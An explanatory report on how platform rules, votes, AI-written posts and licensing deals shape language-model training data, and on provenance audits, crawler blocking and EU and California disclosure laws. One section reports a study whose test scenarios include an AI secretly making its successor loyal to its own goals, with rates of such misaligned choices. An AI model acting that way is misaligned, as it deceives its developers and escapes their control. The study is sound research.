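Wang and colleagues then trained models on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and used the result in Qwen's training, where it improved scores on internal tests by 4% to 8%. They also found that the models initially relied too much on length. Early in training, one model correctly predicted voters' preferences in 82% of the pairs where they had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of those where they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group rose with more data. A developer with little data from a platform that encouraged longer answers might still end up with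 a model that treats length as a sign of quality.

Forum votes now compete with preference data created specifically for training. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a reward model trained partly on ratings by professional annotators and partly on pairs of programs in which one program contained a deliberate bug. Researchers still use SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit votes, for example in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). It is unclear how much OpenAI and Anthropic rely on votes because, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), their January 2026 disclosures name no specific datasets.

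### Advice and moral judgment

The communities in SHP include r/legaladvice, r/AskDocs, r/askphilosophy and the debating community r/changemyview, which supplied nearly 11% of the pairs. (The posts date from before 2023, so they predate the AI-written comments that University of Zurich researchers posted there.)

SHP's creators chose communities whose answers had some objective basis, and they intended the votes to show which reply was more helpful. They warn that the preferred reply may not be the more accurate one, and that the data isn't suitable for teaching a model to avoid harm. They also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. If a model learned from r/AskHR that people should report a dishonest colleague, it would be learning what those users upvote. People in a country where whistleblowers routinely lose their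 jobs might well vote differently.

The thread also shows how a moderation rule could affect data about values. Suppose 100 people reply, with 70 in favor of reporting the colleague and 30 against. If moderators remove half of the minority's replies for encouraging dishonesty, the minority's share falls from 30% to about 18%. A model trained on the remaining text would overestimate how much people agree. A reward model would also be trained on fewer pairs in which the unpopular advice was preferred, including some where it was preferred because the circumstances were unusual.

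Some developers discard the tone and disagreement. For Olmo 3, GPT-4o mini rewrote posts and comments from academic subreddits as multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the text in a late training stage meant to improve knowledge. A test showed gains of 2 to 3 points on knowledge benchmarks. A model trained on a discussion in this form can learn the answer without learning how people argued about it.

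### AI-written text

Developers are willing to train models on AI-written text. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) states that synthetic data made up about 80% of one stage of the model's training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), researchers continued training the same model on 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of either real web pages, AI-written questions and answers based on those pages, or a mixture. Average benchmark scores were 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%, respectively. The researchers chose the real pages, which did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics.

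This is reassuring about facts and skills, but the benchmarks didn't measure values. The AI versions were also based on documents somebody else had written, while an AI-written forum reply may not be based on anybody's experience. If half the replies on r/AskHR came from chatbots, a developer would mistake some of what chatbots advise for what people think. Human votes would help, but voters can choose only among the replies they see.

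A filter like DCLM's might make this worse. Half of its examples of good text were AI-written, and the words that raise a text's score include "Generate", "assistant." and "AI". So it may well score a chatbot's reply higher than a person's, although nobody designed it to.

Reward models trained on old votes may undervalue AI-written answers. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) describes a reward model, trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes, that scored AI-written answers with relevant evidence below irrelevant answers taken from related questions.

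### What models learn from stories about AI

The best evidence that ordinary training text can affect a model's behavior concerns text about AI. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small models (6.9 billion parameters each) on about 550 billion tokens of text, most of it from DCLM's filtered collection.

The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered text. For another, they removed discussion of AI and of hostile nonhuman characters such as HAL 9000, which made up about 9% of the main training data. They trained the remaining two on the unfiltered text plus about 1% AI-written documents, including news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. The AI systems in these documents behaved well in high-stakes situations in one version and badly in the other.

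The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not in the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
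|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Adding bad examples made a modest difference in the situations they covered and none elsewhere.

All four models then went through the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on the bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one, perhaps because the later training could more easily correct behavior that was already familiar. Good examples were nearly as effective when about a tenth as many were added only in the last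 1% of the basic training, giving a final rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout.

These results come from small models choosing between written options, and a model that picks the right option might act differently when it can use tools. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to train each version several times, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. They also used simpler safety training than the leading developers do. The effect of the good examples is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the smaller differences are less certain.

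The added documents were also very different from anything a platform would get by changing its rules. Each covered situation had an average of about 2,800 documents written specifically for it. X's rewards for suggesting uses for Grok Bot came slightly closer, since they probably produced some cheerful posts about AI, but a post about using an assistant to plan a trip has little in common with a story about an AI that refuses to deceive its developers.

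### Which platform changes could matter

Small amounts of planted text can affect how a model behaves, and harmful data can pass developers' screening. A change on a platform therefore doesn't have to be large to matter. However, planted text usually repeats one message, while most of the changes described in earlier sections were spread thinly over many subjects.

A shift toward personal advice, like the one Google's AI summaries seem to have caused on Reddit, is probably among the less worrying changes because developers can correct the balance between topics. Olmo 3's team, for example, chose the proportions of its 24 web topics. But developers can't correct a change in what workplace advice recommends by choosing how much of it to include. A drop in dissenting replies would therefore be more serious, though none of the platforms examined earlier is known to have removed dissent to please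 AI buyers.

Stack Overflow's decision to let less experienced people vote affects preference data directly, and the results for mathematics votes suggest that the effect could spread beyond programming. The effect should be small for now, because questions from the first seven months of 2026 make up only about 0.05% of the archive, though the new voters can also vote on old answers, which would increase it somewhat.

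The increase in AI-written text is the most likely of these changes to have reached models already, because it began altering Stack Overflow's answers before the large licensing deals of 2024. Licensing didn't cause this increase, but a platform that rewards people for posting could add to it, as LinkedIn may have done with its badges.

It isn't clear that anyone has yet traced a change made for AI buyers through to a model's values. Tice and colleagues varied the documents directly, and the voting experiments didn't track effects beyond the votes. A platform that keeps deleted posts could help researchers run a more direct test. They could train one model on a forum's public archive and another on the same archive with the removed replies restored, then ask both models whether to report the colleague who pads expense claims.

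## What records show where training data came from

To compare models trained with and without a forum's removed replies, researchers would need to know what moderators removed and when. Most datasets don't include this information. Existing records mainly help developers decide whether they can legally use the data, and a dataset can be legal to use even if a platform changed its rules to please AI buyers.

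### One answer, before and after a rule change

To detect content shaping, a researcher would need a record of whether an unpaid person, a paid person or a program wrote a post, when they wrote it, what the platform accepted at the time and what reward it offered. The record would also need to include dated votes, later edits, removals and the terms on which a developer got the post.

Suppose that in March a plumber answers a question on a home-repair forum about a leaking valve. She writes that she fitted the cheap valve twice, it leaked both times, and she now buys brass. On June 1 the forum starts selling its posts to an AI developer. It also starts paying $2 for each answer in numbered steps and removing answers that only describe personal experience. In July the plumber rewrites her answer.

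| | The answer in March | The same answer in July |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Her experience with two valves | Six numbered steps |
| Author | A plumber, unpaid | The same plumber, paid $2 |
| Rule in force | Any answer on the subject | No answers based only on experience |
| Votes | 40 | 45, five of them cast after the edit |
| Other replies on the page | 9 | 4, after moderators removed 5 |
| License to AI developers | None | Paid per answer since June 1 |

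A crawler that fetches the page in September and saves only the text and web address will record the six steps but not the earlier story about the leaking valves. The address is the same as it was in March, so it doesn't show that the text has changed. If the developer also saves the vote count, the steps will be credited with 45 votes, although 40 of those were for the story. A reward model trained on such data could learn that people prefer numbered steps, even though most of the voters never saw the steps.

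A collection date helps only a little in tracing where text came from. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) explains that FineWeb-Edu keeps the collection date and exact URL for each piece of text. This is the date the crawler fetched the page, which may be years after somebody wrote it. If a researcher had copies of a forum answer from two dates, they could see that the answer had changed, but not that the forum had paid for the change.

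Keeping the missing information need not take much work. Rules and rewards usually apply to a whole site or community, so one dated list of changes to them would cover every post, as long as each post had the dates it was written and edited.

### Missing and mistaken licenses

The best-known audits of training datasets come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI and legal researchers. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2023) examined 1,858 datasets used to fine-tune language models, including the Reddit preference pairs in SHP. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where developers find datasets, listed no license for 69% to 72% of these datasets. The group cut that share to about 31% by tracing each dataset back to its creators. The sites also listed a license more permissive than the real one in 16% to 29% of cases, often because someone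 had mistaken a project's software license for its data license.

The group's own records are much more detailed than those on the three sites, but they wouldn't show the forum's $2 payment. They list the institutions that compiled each dataset, not the people who wrote the text. They give the dataset's release date, but the text could be far older. They also list the text's original source, such as Reddit. Volunteers went through about 500 academic papers to identify these sources.

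*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 3,916 datasets. Only a quarter of the text datasets had licenses that ruled out commercial use, but 99.8% of the text, measured by length, had at least one source with such a restriction. OpenAI's models generated much of this text, and the company's terms forbid using their output to build competing models. Lawyers dispute whether those terms bind someone who got the text secondhand. The 99.8% figure is therefore better evidence that restrictions disappear from the records than that developers are breaking the law.

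Those audits describe the market in 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have found similar problems. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that when programmers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive license terms in 35.5% of cases. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that of 1,015 datasets labeled as allowing almost any use, only 2.3% included both the full license and a copyright notice.

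The most recent audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared license. Some datasets had a "share-alike" license, which requires anyone who adapts the work to pass on the same terms. That requirement reached the application in only 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7%.

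A popular dataset appears in thousands of chains, so a few datasets heavily influence these percentages. One-tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model had a definite license but its data did not, so correcting a small number of records would help a great deal. The study could cover only models whose makers declare their training data, which is about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and nobody knows whether the others are better or worse.

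### Websites that turn crawlers away

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied three large public training collections. They used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages, to see how each site's instructions to crawlers had changed since 2016. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites that completely barred at least one AI-related crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%, and among the largest sources it had risen from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. These shares include sites that barred only OpenAI, so other developers could still collect some of this text.

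Restrictions have continued to spread, though probably more slowly. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews research that found an initial surge in restrictions followed by slower growth, and a small but rising number of sites that explicitly invite AI crawlers. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most-visited websites and found that 10.6% fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, including 25.2% of the top thousand.

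Some publishers' robots.txt files, which tell crawlers what they may access, show signs of licensing deals. The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. An outsider can infer from such a file that a deal probably exists, but can't tell what the AI company is paying for.

Blocking also changes which text remains available. Among news outlets that a media-rating site considers highly factual, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those it rates low. In FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes, the share of text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% in the first 2020 release to 0.26% in the first 2025 release. Blocking may not explain the whole drop, and the share of FineWeb that scored well for educational quality rose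 slightly over a similar period. Researchers could measure this shift from web addresses and dates alone, but they couldn't do the same for the home-repair forum.

### Royalties can improve the records

A seller that pays royalties has to know which items it sold. Shutterstock, for instance, must track whose pictures go into each dataset so it can divide its contributors' fund. The home-repair forum would have a record of the $2 it paid the plumber, and probably of the date, but it would have no accounting reason to record the five replies its moderators removed.

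Most sellers don't face even this limited requirement, since few public deals share revenue with the people who made the content. Jia and colleagues argue that a one-time payment also leaves the original creators with no financial reason to maintain records of consent or watch for misuse. Tracking gets harder once training begins, because a developer would have to record which filters it applied and how it combined work from perhaps millions of people. Existing tools require someone to add much of this information by hand.

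### Licensing can also close the public copies

A free public copy competes with a paid license, so a platform that sells data has a reason to restrict the copies outsiders use. In August 2025, Reddit limited the Wayback Machine to saving its homepage, which excluded individual posts, comments and profiles. A spokesperson said that AI companies had scraped Reddit through the archive in violation of its policies, according to The Decoder's *Reddit says AI companies misused the Wayback Machine to scrape its content*. Ars Technica's *Reddit blocks Internet Archive to end sneaky AI scraping* reports that Reddit didn't identify the companies, and that it also cited privacy because the archive kept material since removed from the site. Both reasons are plausible, but Reddit also had a commercial one, since it sells AI developers access to the same posts.

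Researchers who study moderation need removed posts. Saved pages could also show what a community's rules were on a given date, but the limit ended that for new pages. Independent research on Reddit relies on copies that outsiders keep. For example, the study of Google's AI summaries needed comment counts for more than 100,000 communities from before and after the summaries launched.

Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) reported in January that The New York Times, The Guardian, the Financial Times and many papers owned by Gannett were also blocking or limiting the Internet Archive. MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard* reported that a Times spokesperson objected to the archive giving AI companies and others "unfettered access" to its articles without permission. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* quoted The Guardian's Robert Hahn calling the archive's API "an obvious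 place" for AI companies to extract the newspaper's work. Hahn described a risk, whereas Reddit said the scraping had already happened.

Hahn's job includes licensing. *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive* (2026) argues that publishers want to sell their back catalogs to AI companies as well as protect them. In April, Fortune (2026) cited a count of 241 sites that blocked the archive's crawler, 23 of them news organizations. A month later, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reported restrictions at papers owned by McClatchy, Advance Local, Tribune Publishing and other chains. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told reporters that it has controls against large-scale extraction.

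Stack Overflow has been less restrictive. For years it published its whole archive as a free "data dump" on the Internet Archive. The dump comes unusually close to the record needed for the plumber's answer, because it includes past versions of posts and dated votes, though not deleted posts. Since 2024, people have had to log in to download it and agree not to use it to train language models. In *The changing state of the Internet and related business models*, the company objected that AI developers were using people's work without credit, and said it wanted to protect community data while keeping it available for non-commercial use. Researchers can still get the file under these terms, but only as long as the company keeps providing it.

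These restrictions will make some of the audits above hard to repeat. *Consent in Crisis* had to leave out sites it couldn't find in the Wayback Machine, and a new version would have to leave out more. The missing sites would include many that sell their content, so the new audit would be least complete for the sites most relevant to licensing.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Companies describe the types and amounts of data and list their sources, including public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data and AI-generated text. They also explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, according to CADE's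 *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the form requires less detail about licensed data, which would include data sold by Reddit.

The rule has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Mondaq reports that the Commission will act on complaints but won't audit the training content itself.

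When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, looked for companies' public summaries of their training data. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives most of them a C for transparency and a C- or D for usefulness. These grades are the lab's preliminary judgment, but some omissions are easy to check. None of the companies named the specific websites they crawled, although the form asks for them.

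Anthropic published a separate summary for each model, so readers can see how related models differ, but it described some of its data only as collected "up to" a certain date. Google published a single document for a broad family of models, even where the models' training differed significantly. The lab also found that most companies list Common Crawl, the public web archive, without giving the version. Common Crawl releases dated versions, so without the version a reader can't tell whether a page entered the training data before or after a platform changed its rules.

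California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train any generative AI system offered to Californians and released since January 2022. Goodwin (2026) counts 12 categories of required information. They include the data's sources, when the developer collected it, whether collection is continuing and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data.

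xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, and xAI asked an appeals court to overturn that decision. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a background page from an advocacy group, expected a ruling by the end of the year. The law was apparently still in force in early December.

Neither law would require anyone to disclose what happened on the home-repair forum. A developer could report that it had licensed text from a private company and had been collecting it since June. It would not have to mention the $2 payments or the ban on answers based only on experience, and it might not know about them. Both laws apply to the developer and require nothing from the forum that made the changes.

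### Trade secrets and privacy

xAI argues that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The argument has some force. A rival that learned which collection had improved a competitor's model could try to buy the same one. But the judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the law as modest on its face, and summaries like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which name no specific datasets, would give a rival very little.

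Platforms have much less reason to keep their old rules and rewards secret. People can't respond to a reward they don't know about, so the forum had to announce its $2 payment. A dated list of such changes would give competitors almost no new information. Ranking is more sensitive because spammers could exploit the details, but a platform could disclose when and why it made a major change without publishing the formula. It could also disclose whether a license pays by volume and whether the buyer asked for particular kinds of content, without giving the price.

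Privacy is a stronger objection, because a complete record would preserve things people wanted to take back. Someone who described a dishonest colleague on r/AskHR might delete the post after realizing the colleague could recognize it. A file of every edit and vote could also help identify the person behind an anonymous account. For most purposes, researchers don't need a complete record. They need to know whether an author was paid, not the author's name, and monthly counts of removals under each rule would often be enough to show that moderation had become stricter.

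Training one model with the removed replies and another without them would require the replies themselves, not just counts. A platform could reasonably erase posts that users deleted themselves and let researchers study posts that moderators removed, under an agreement not to identify anyone. Some people whose posts were removed would probably still object, and the platform would need a way for them to have those posts erased too.
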